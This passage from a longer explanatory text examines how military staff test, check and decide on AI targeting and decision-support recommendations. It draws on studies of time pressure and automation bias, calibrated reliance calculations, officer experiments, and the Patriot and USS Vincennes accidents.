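### Taking a step that the unit can undo

An urgent recommendation may leave no time for a trial, but a commander can sometimes act on a small part of it. Suppose software predicts an attack in the north and recommends moving the main defence there. The commander could send a drone north and start moving the reserve, while everyone else stays in place.

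A commander can reverse such a step only for a while. Say the reserve takes 20 minutes to drive north and arrives at 06:20, and the commander wants it back by 07:00 in case the attack comes in the south after all. It has to turn round by 06:40, so the commander has 20 minutes after it arrives to find out more before the trial becomes a commitment.

It helps to decide beforehand how the unit will respond to each result. The plans that Vidra and colleagues tested can include a branch in which reconnaissance determines whether a force strikes or withdraws. A commander could write "if the drone sees bridging equipment, the reserve stays; if it sees none by 06:35, the reserve comes back". Without such a rule, it is tempting to treat whatever the drone sees as confirmation of the recommendation.

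A small step can expose a factual error, such as the belief that a blocked road is open, more reliably than any simulation. It may also change the situation, because an enemy who sees the reserve drive north may attack in the south. A drone that finds nothing may have missed troops hidden in a wood. If someone shoots at the scouts, the unit can pull them back but can't undo any losses. The officials who called off the operation against the Chinese ship could recall the planes, but they could not have undone a boarding.

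### Why a good result can mislead

A simulator may contain the same mistake as the plan. If a flood has carried away the bridge in the earlier example but the software's map still shows it, a simulator using that map will let the company drive across. The staff can catch this only by getting a new picture of the river.

The same thing can happen with assumptions about the enemy. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November that the department plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in its wargames. That would make it easier to play many games. But if the tool overlooks a weakness when it plans for the friendly side, it may also fail to exploit that weakness when it plays the enemy. Niewood acknowledged that adversaries "may think differently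 than we do" and that the Air Force doesn't really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real combat. A staff can reduce the problem by having someone who has not seen the plan choose the enemy's first moves.

Simulators also have ordinary bugs. Vidra and colleagues discovered that one of their settings, which was supposed to change how the program framed a scenario, had no effect on the plans, because changing it left the results exactly the same. A staff can run the same kind of test by removing a bridge that the plan depends on from the simulator and checking that the plan then fails.

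A good outcome may also be luck. Suppose a good plan succeeds 80 percent of the time and a poor one 40 percent, and a commander thinks the recommended plan is equally likely to be good or poor. One success raises the chance that the plan is good from 50 percent to 67 percent, and three in a row raise it to 89 percent. A real operation happens only once, but a simulator can provide those repetitions if it models chance properly.

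When a result comes late, people may correct the wrong thing. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. They recruited 30 video game players and analysed the results of 26. Each player had five aircraft to defend one carrier and attack another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the battle went on. Everyone played six games. Players could watch the score but were not shown which earlier decision had caused it.

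Neither adviser was ideal. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, whereas players scored best by sending them later and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often kept the same defence and attacked later in the next game, a change they made much less often after a good game. They also became more cautious overall after heavy losses.

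Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players, who were not soldiers, often blamed the wrong part of the system. The researchers have not yet analysed the questionnaires about trust in each adviser, so their data show what players changed but not why. A player who delays an attack also keeps more aircraft back for defence, so the change may have been a reasonable attempt to fix the real problem. Nobody received immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment cannot show that delayed feedback caused the mistake.

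A headquarters that uses one system to find targets and another to choose weapons could plausibly still have this problem. If a strike misses because the target moved, the staff may wrongly stop trusting the weapons tool. To find out which prediction failed, the staff can write down each system's prediction before the strike, such as "truck still at the crossroads at 14:19" and "sensor finds it through the haze", and check them separately.

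### Where trying out ends

A commander can test a recommendation for a lethal strike only until the weapon can no longer be recalled. Before then, the commander can wargame the strike, send a drone to look at the target, and even launch the aircraft, because the pilot can still turn back. The strike itself cannot be undone, so what the commander learns afterwards may help with the next target but cannot help the people it hit.

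The first few strikes on a list also do not reliably test the rest. If 10 of 100 targets are wrong and the unit strikes them in random order, there is a 58 percent chance that the first five are all correct. The unit might then speed up with all 10 wrong targets still on the list. Some errors are also hard to see from the air afterwards. At Minab, anyone who checked only whether the missile had hit the building would have recorded the strike as a success.

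## How time pressure changes the way people check

People who are short of time tend to look at less information, rely more on the advice, or sometimes ignore it, and they rarely do the same checks faster. Psychologists have measured this by giving people automated advice and varying how much time they had to act on it. The participants were mostly students and paid volunteers, though a few recent studies used doctors and military officers.

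### Following more bad advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules, and one medicine fitted best. An AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. All the rules were on the screen, so volunteers could check any recommendation.

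In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw a timer that gave them 60 seconds for each alien. The timer turned red when it ran out, but people could still answer. Some groups saw the advice immediately, and others saw it only after giving a first answer.

| Advice | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | |
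| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | |
| Shown at once | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Shown at once | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

People shown the advice from the start followed bad advice much more often when timed, but their accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that the second-best medicine counted as bad advice but still earned half marks. People who rely on an adviser also follow more of its good advice. A targeting cell may get no partial credit for a second-best choice, so the 59 percent rate of following bad advice matters more there than the 74 percent accuracy.

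In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes for 159 people and found no significant rise in over-reliance. However, people who had worked against the timer kept up much the same pace after it disappeared. A crew that has just been through a rush might likewise keep checking at the same pace when it has plenty of time.

### Looking at less

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each image people looked at before deciding. They gave 45 novices X-ray images of bags and either 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife. Participants could see only a small part of the image at a time, through a window they moved with the mouse. For half the images, they also had an automated aid that was right 85 percent of the time.

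People who had 10 seconds to check a bag for weapons were right 90 percent of the time. Those who had 5 seconds were right 84 percent of the time, mostly because they missed more weapons. When a bag contained no weapon, the hurried group gave up after uncovering less of it. They also did about 5 percentage points worse when a weapon was outside its usual quarter of the image, while the group with more time found it equally well anywhere. A hurried analyst who always starts with the main gate of a compound may similarly never reach the east wall.

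People searched empty bags less when they had the aid, but the shorter time limit did not make them depend on it more. They had little reason to, because they were right 88 percent of the time without it.

In a second study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for letters in simulated medical images, with or without a highly reliable aid. People again searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid. Time pressure hurt their performance only when they worked without the aid, but even with the aid they did worse than they would have by always agreeing with it.

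There is less evidence on whether hurried people open fewer sources. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of AI use at hackathons, programmers who preferred to review AI output in small pieces said they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. These are self-reports from coding contests, but an analyst who usually opens every report behind a summary could easily open fewer of them when rushed.

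### Time before the advice and time after it

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants solve spatial puzzles and estimate numbers of objects, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. They separately varied how long people had to give their first answer and how long they had to reconsider it.

The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. Shortening the second period made people less likely to follow the AI. People generally kept their first answer. Time pressure can therefore lead people to reject correct recommendations as well as accept wrong ones. A planner who has settled on the southern route and sees a contrary recommendation 20 seconds before the deadline may well ignore it, even if it is right.

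Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, summarise research in this area differently, writing that people are less likely to follow advice blindly when they have enough time after receiving it. Both can be true, since people with more time might accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, and a count of all accepted suggestions would not distinguish between the two.

### Newer studies with experts and officers

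Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and did so again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both sessions, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

Average reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. But the experts did not accept wrong advice more often. In each condition, a wrong AI estimate turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases. (A judgment was correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.) The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. With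 so few cases, chance may explain part of the difference.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that hurried experts relied more on the AI overall but were less influenced by whether its advice repeated their own mistakes. The researchers had expected this influence to grow under time pressure. One possible explanation is that hurried experts relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

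*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a strike decision. Its participants, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. The researchers expected time pressure to increase over-reliance, but reported that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. Participants' average rating of their own responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice and from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. The researchers counted attacks rather than how often participants accepted wrong advice, so the results do not show whether checking got worse.

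Time pressure may affect longer tasks differently. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply, decide whether to accept the polluter's offer, and explain why. Among people given 10 minutes, those who had a chatbot from the start wrote better arguments, averaging 3.5 to 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 for those without one. Among people given 30 minutes, those who began on their own tended to do better. People who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

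In the researchers' tests, the chatbot never misrepresented a document, so the benefit under time pressure depends on an accurate summary. If the summary is wrong, a reader who remembers little of the sources is less likely to notice.

### Why the results conflict

These newer studies support the earlier finding that hurried people rely more on advice, but they don't support the claim that hurried people generally accept more wrong advice. The older evidence was mixed too. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid and did at least as well as it did alone.

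If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and a hurried person 80 percent, following the aid more often will usually help. In the luggage study, where people outperformed the aid, following it more often would have hurt. The timing of the advice also matters, because people who see it before answering can save time by agreeing, while people who have already answered can save time by not reconsidering.

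The time limits also differ. Swaroop and colleagues' timer only reminded people to hurry, while the luggage screeners lost their chance to answer after 5 or 10 seconds. Asking for help more often is also different from checking it less. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tightened the timing near the end of a task matching missiles to missions, people used the automation more often, but there was no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem.

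### Short checks that are hard to do

Two checks can take the same time but differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers call the mental effort a check demands its verification complexity, an idea associated with a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to multitasking, but that the bias also appears when people have only one task. The difficulty of checking the output may partly explain the single-task cases.

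Suppose an analyst has 30 seconds to check a building. Reading the date on an image takes little effort. Comparing the building's shape in two pictures, taken from different angles and shown on separate screens, may take no longer, but it is harder because the analyst has to remember the first shape, mentally rotate it and allow for the difference in scale. An analyst who loses track has to start again.

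This effort also rarely uncovers an error. If 1 recommendation in 50 is wrong, 49 out of 50 hard checks will only confirm what the screen already showed. A tired or busy analyst can easily start to treat the check as optional, even though there is time for it. Showing both pictures side by side at the same scale and orientation could therefore help more than allowing another 30 seconds.

### Interruptions, fatigue and reliable systems

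Hard checks take longer, so other work is more likely to interrupt them. If radio calls arrive at random, once a minute on average, a 30-second check has a 61 percent chance of finishing before the next call, and a 90-second check has a 22 percent chance. A reviewer who writes down each result can resume after the call, but one who relied on memory will probably have to start over.

Stress affects some parts of a check more than others. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. In a headquarters, an analyst under similar stress might open the right image but forget to tell the commander that it is three years old.

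Fatigue has received less attention. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* because little was known about how an operator's condition changes the effects of a decision aid. One could reasonably expect tired people to skip the checks that rely most on memory, but they might also become more careful if they know they are tired.

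Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that unreliable aids can lead people to ignore good advice, and highly reliable ones can lead them to accept bad advice. If a system is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an analyst handles 20 a day, the analyst will see an error about once every ten working days. On most days, an analyst who checks nothing gets the same results as one who checks carefully, and finishes earlier.

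Short experiments are poorly suited to measuring how users' behaviour changes as they gain experience with a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

### Changing what the screen shows

Hiding the advice until a person has recorded a first judgment can protect the check. Under time pressure, this lowered the share of bad advice that Swaroop and colleagues' participants followed from 59 to 44 percent, but added 14 seconds to each puzzle. About 40 recommendations in 100 were wrong or second-best, so it prevented roughly 6 false acceptances per 100 puzzles. Each one prevented took nearly 4 minutes of extra work, a small delay before an air strike but more time than is available when a missile is 100 seconds away.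 Overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The benefit also varied from person to person. Hurried participants who tended to follow bad advice were more accurate on hard puzzles when they answered first (70 percent compared with 55). The others did about as well when they saw the advice immediately, and they were faster. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test before a unit uses it to assign different screens to different people.

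Showing people the system's reasoning has had mixed results. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More information about the reasoning made their decisions more accurate, but did not reduce the harm from having less time. In another experiment, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that this information also sped up correct decisions.

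But people can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants doing a similar task could verify the advice with a calculator, at a financial penalty. They used it more often when the decision was risky. When the system showed more of its reasoning, they used the calculator less and their decisions were no more accurate. An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something a person can check quickly, such as the line of a report that names the cargo.

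Fluent explanations may slow people down without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that different explanations changed how much people relied on AI predictions but not how accurate people were overall. People were slowest with the most persuasive version, even though timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

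A confidence score takes only a second or so to read, and it can help people choose what to check if the system is wrong more often when its score is low. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and 8 of those are among the 20 with the lowest scores. An analyst with time for 20 checks would check 8 of the wrong ones by taking the lowest scores, compared with an average of 2 by choosing at random. The score would not help reveal an error caused by an outdated database entry if the software treated the entry as certain.

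Forced pauses take time, and it is less certain that they help. None of these experiments tested a simple delay before the approve button becomes active. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that extra time after the advice can make people more likely to follow it, and a person with nothing to do during a pause may just wait. A pause is more likely to help if the user has to do something in it, such as enter the date of the newest image, though people can start typing the date out of habit.

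### How far the laboratory results carry over

The pathology study gives some reason to expect the same tendency in trained people, since experts also relied more on the AI when hurried. The more experienced experts relied on it less overall. But Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, and the same is true of a targeting cell with a long list of targets.

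Soldiers could check more carefully than volunteers do because they know the task, they can ask a colleague, and a mistake may kill someone. In the calculator experiment, people checked more when they had more money at stake. Fear and exhaustion could make soldiers check less carefully, and no ethical experiment can reproduce real danger.

Swaroop and colleagues' adviser gave bad advice 40 percent of the time and the luggage aid was wrong 15 percent of the time, so participants had frequent reminders to check. An operational system that is wrong much less often would give its users fewer reminders, so the experiments may understate how far checking declines over months of use. Their results are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size, which a unit would have to measure with its own people and software.

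### Signs that checking has collapsed

A supervisor can't see whether someone is thinking, but can see some of what people do when they check. Several changes should prompt a closer look:

- Approval times no longer vary with difficulty. If analysts used to spend 40 seconds on an isolated bunker and 4 minutes on a building in a town, and now spend 30 seconds on both, they have probably stopped examining the hard cases.
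- People approve recommendations without opening the images or reports behind them.
- Rejections almost disappear even though the system has not improved, or people start dismissing warnings within a second or two.
- Written reasons become identical, or repeat the software's explanation word for word.
- Nobody records anything as unchecked, even on days when the drone feed was down.
- Reviewers can't say what evidence would have made them reject the last recommendation they approved.

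Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Experienced analysts get faster, and a run of easy targets will produce few rejections. The supervisor can pick two or three recent approvals, including a difficult one, and ask the analyst to go through the evidence again.

People may not be checking even when the figures look normal. In the pathology study, the experts accepted wrong advice equally often with and without the countdown, so a simple count would have missed the larger errors. Long approval times can also mislead, because an analyst who spends four minutes reading a persuasive explanation may never open the image.

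## Deciding whether to accept, change or reject

If a reviewer checks a recommendation and agrees with it, the decision is usually easy. If the reviewer and the system disagree about a factual question with only two possible answers, one of them is wrong, and there may be no time to find out which. The reviewer then has to judge which is more likely to be right, and whether the likelihood is high enough to justify the action.

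### Who is probably right

In an invented example, a system and an analyst each decide whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The system is right 90 percent of the time and the analyst 80 percent. Their errors are independent, so the analyst is no more likely to be wrong about the vehicles that the system gets wrong. For 100 vehicles, the average result is:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
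| System right | 72 | 18 |
| System wrong | 8 | 2 |

They disagree about 26 vehicles, and the system is right about 18 of them, or 69 percent. They agree about the other 74 and are right about 97 percent of those.

Suppose dust then cuts the system's accuracy to 60 percent, while the analyst, who has a clearer picture from another drone, stays at 80. They now disagree about 44 vehicles, and the system is right about 12 of them, or 27 percent. When they disagree, the analyst should therefore usually accept the system's answer on a clear day but keep their own in the dust.

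In practice, calibrated reliance means siding with the system only when it is more likely than the analyst to be right. Over 100 vehicles in clear weather and 100 in dust, an analyst who always sides with the system gets 150 right, one who never does gets 160, and one who does so only in clear weather gets 170. But the analyst has to know that dust affects the software, and the label on the screen may look the same in both conditions. If dust also cuts the analyst's own accuracy to 60 percent, the analyst and the system are equally likely to be right when they disagree in dust.

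Shared errors change the figures too. If the system and the analyst keep their original accuracy but use the same old map, they might both be wrong about 8 vehicles instead of 2. When they agree, they are then right 91 percent of the time, down from 97 percent. When they disagree, the system is right 86 percent of the time, because the analyst shares most of its errors.

The 69 percent figure also averages two kinds of disagreement in which the system's accuracy can differ widely. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, and both the system and the analyst are as accurate with launchers as with trucks. In 90 cases, the system labels a vehicle a launcher and the analyst calls it a truck. Only 18 of these vehicles are launchers, so the system is right 20 percent of the time. When the analyst sees a launcher and the system a truck, the system is right 95 percent of the time.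 Even when both identify a launcher, they are right only 80 percent of the time, because there are so many trucks to mistake for one. A recommendation to strike usually involves a claim that something uncommon is present, so a reviewer's objection to one may deserve more weight than overall accuracy alone would justify.

### How sure is sure enough

If a system recommends firing and has a 69 percent chance of being right, it has a 31 percent chance of being wrong. The illustrative losses in the net-value formula are 100 units for acting on wrong advice and 20 for refusing right advice. The expected loss is therefore 0.31 × 100 = 31 units for firing and 0.69 × 20 ≈ 14 units for holding fire, so the commander should hold fire even though the system is probably right.

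More generally, if L is the loss from acting wrongly and G the loss from wrongly holding back, it is worth acting only when the chance of error is below

G / (L + G)

With these numbers, the highest acceptable chance of error is 20/120, or about 17 percent. If the recommendation is only to send a drone, a mistake might do 1 unit of harm instead of 100, and the limit rises to 95 percent. The commander should send the drone on the same evidence that was too weak for a strike. For a ship that may be under attack, holding fire could be as disastrous as firing at the wrong aircraft. The limit is then 50 percent, so a 31 percent chance of error would no longer rule out firing.

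The rule has the same legal and practical limits as the net-value formula, but it shows why the reviewer should estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right and separately decide how high that probability must be to accept it. A reviewer who merges these judgments may call a good identification unreliable because the strike would be dangerous, or accept a poor one because the target is important.

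### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers handle disagreement with a machine. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part, and 236 did. They compared these cadets with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries.

Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested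 or still in testing.

The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because a hidden feature in the harder ones made it impossible to verify the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 of the easier rounds (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). Both totals include rounds in which the advice was right. Since about half the advice was wrong by design, the rates among rounds with wrong advice were roughly twice as high.

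The regression confirms this after adjusting for practice score, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Across 870 rounds with wrong advice, cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of following it (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets' odds of following it were about 61 percent lower (logit coefficient −0.937, standard error 0.371). A linear regression put the gap at 10.5 percentage points.

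False rejection is much harder to measure from the results. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4 percent of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 of those roughly 258 rounds were classed as aversion. In many of them, the cadets had presumably already identified the aircraft correctly, so they had nothing to switch. The percentages therefore do not show how often either group refused good advice, or that the two groups were equally likely to refuse it.

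How much attention the advice deserved is also debatable. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, and the AI was right about half the time. If those rates held in the test and the errors were independent, the AI was right in only 23 percent of its disagreements with cadets. Civilians got 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, so the AI would likewise have been right in about half of its disagreements with them. Nobody told the participants that the advice was so poor, so they could not have known this. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which was sensible, although the description had no connection with accuracy in this experiment.

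The gap in false acceptance is large enough to take seriously, but the reason for it is unclear. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, and someone who recognises an aircraft has a good reason to ignore wrong advice about it. The regression adjusts for this, but only with a score from five untimed practice rounds. Cadets have also had military and AI training, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of training. The number of false acceptances, 20, is small, and students working for a small course bonus may not decide as they would when defending a ship.

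### Knowing a little about AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used the same task to survey about 9,000 civilian adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries ranging from Sweden and Japan to Russia and China. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They changed it slightly more often in harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well during practice.

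Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience, and estimated how often people with different scores would change their answer after AI advice. The estimate rose from 20 percent at the lowest score to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest score. They liken this to the overconfidence of beginners, who learn what a technology can do before they learn where it fails.

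That explanation is plausible, but the measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. A person who changed an answer in 16 percent of rounds could be judging the advice well or ignoring good advice. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale. The safest conclusion for a unit is that someone who has just learned to use a system may be more inclined to defer to it than someone who has never used one.

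### Soldiers who discount the machine

Two other experiments with military participants found little sign of automatic deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports both experiments, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

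This shows that the source of a recommendation affected people's decisions, but not that they were wrong to prefer the human officers. That would depend on how accurate each source was. People may be sensible to demand more from software when a strike would be near civilians, provided they demand as much from a human officer.

The result also seems hard to reconcile with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, which is possible. They also weren't working through a long list for superiors who wanted more targets, and an officer who distrusts software may still approve its output under that kind of pressure. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

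*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the second experiment, which took place at Australia's defence academy in 2024. In it, 81 trainee officers watched short films and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. In some films, a label like those from image-recognition software named what the person was carrying or wearing, correctly or incorrectly. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees made the right decision.

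The trainees needed the help. In one set of films, the person carried either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees did far worse when it was a camera. If the model is an ordinary logit, its estimates for the sharper footage imply about 93 percent correct decisions with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. Many trainees evidently shot someone holding a camera, some of them despite a correct label.

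The trainees may have paid so little attention to the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. They could also see the person for themselves, which an analyst with a list of names often cannot do. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that a general warning about unreliable AI may lead people to ignore the AI, and that they would do better to know which labels tend to be wrong.

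### What makes officers trust AI

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated each from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The study was a conjoint experiment, which means that Lushenko varied nine features of the descriptions at random to estimate how much each feature changed the average rating.

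| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of striking | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia also had it.

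The officers evidently did not trust AI blindly. But civilian deaths had nearly three times the effect of precision, and only precision is much help in judging whether a particular output is correct. An officer might reasonably refuse to use an accurate system that kills many civilians. But neither those deaths nor the system's compliance with international rules shows whether it has identified a tank correctly.

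One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Under the rule given earlier, a 5 percent limit on error implies that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target. Asking officers for such a figure could reveal disagreements about acceptable risk before they argue over a live target.

The experiment measured what officers said about imaginary technologies, some with unlikely combinations of features. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The results are weak evidence of whether an officer who claims to distrust a system will overrule it during a crisis.

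### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe both failed. The accidents began with an error in an automated decision aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse. These were false acceptances, in which people trusted a system that was wrong, though the account does not describe what the crews saw or how long they had to question it.

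Kahn and colleagues present the other disaster, the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes*, as the reverse case, in which the crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts this. In an endorsement attached to the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, a task left to people.

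The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's equipment and its crew gave different pictures of what followed:

| | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | The main radar system held only a Mode III code, which civil aircraft use; a separate console registered a military Mode II code once | The aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter |
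| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Aircraft type | Nothing, until an operator entered "F-14" | F-14 |

The stray military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the console at the airfield, and the console did not automatically follow the airliner after take-off. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, so the operator reported the airliner as an F-14. From then on, the display showed the operator's guess in the same way as any other entry.

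The mistake about height is harder to understand. One petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, while the read-out at the same station would have shown it climbing. Three others supported the report, but it is unclear whether they did so independently. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed it on unchecked and told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." General George Crist, then head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

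"Algorithm aversion" is therefore a poor description of the case, because nobody decided that the height reading was wrong. Within a few minutes, crew members under great stress didn't look at that reading and gave far too much weight to a single reading from another machine.

It is uncertain whether knowing the correct height would have saved the 290 people on board. Crowe doubted that this fact alone would have been decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, did not answer warnings, and could have attacked from its actual height. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Both concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on the information he had, which included several false reports from people he trusted. He had less than five minutes from first learning of the threat and, by Crist's account, less than one minute for the final decision.

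Early official statements help explain why summaries of the case differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe at first said the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Defaults mattered in both disasters. Patriot crews habitually relied on the automated settings. In the Gulf, task force guidance was to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction. With such a default, a crew has to look for proof that an aircraft is harmless, and may not find it in the few minutes available.

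For both the Patriot crews and the *Vincennes*, asking which instrument or person directly observed what was being claimed would be a more useful habit than trusting machines less. Trusting machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given people on the *Vincennes* another reason not to look at the height reading. That reading came from the ship's radar, whereas the crew inferred that the aircraft was an F-14 from one code, seen once.

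### Choices between yes and no

A commander who can neither accept a recommendation nor safely reject it has other options. If the checker has found a specific mistake, such as an unsuitable weapon, the staff can correct it and check the new version. If the facts are in doubt, the commander can narrow the action, delay it, ask for another source or refer the decision to a superior.

Narrowing the action works when the doubtful part can be separated from the rest and the smaller action is still useful. For example, the evidence may be good for a launcher in an open field but weak for a command post in the house beside it. The commander can then approve only the strike on the launcher, as long as the weapon will not also hit the house. If the doubt is about the launcher itself, a smaller weapon does not help much, because the strike may still kill the wrong people.

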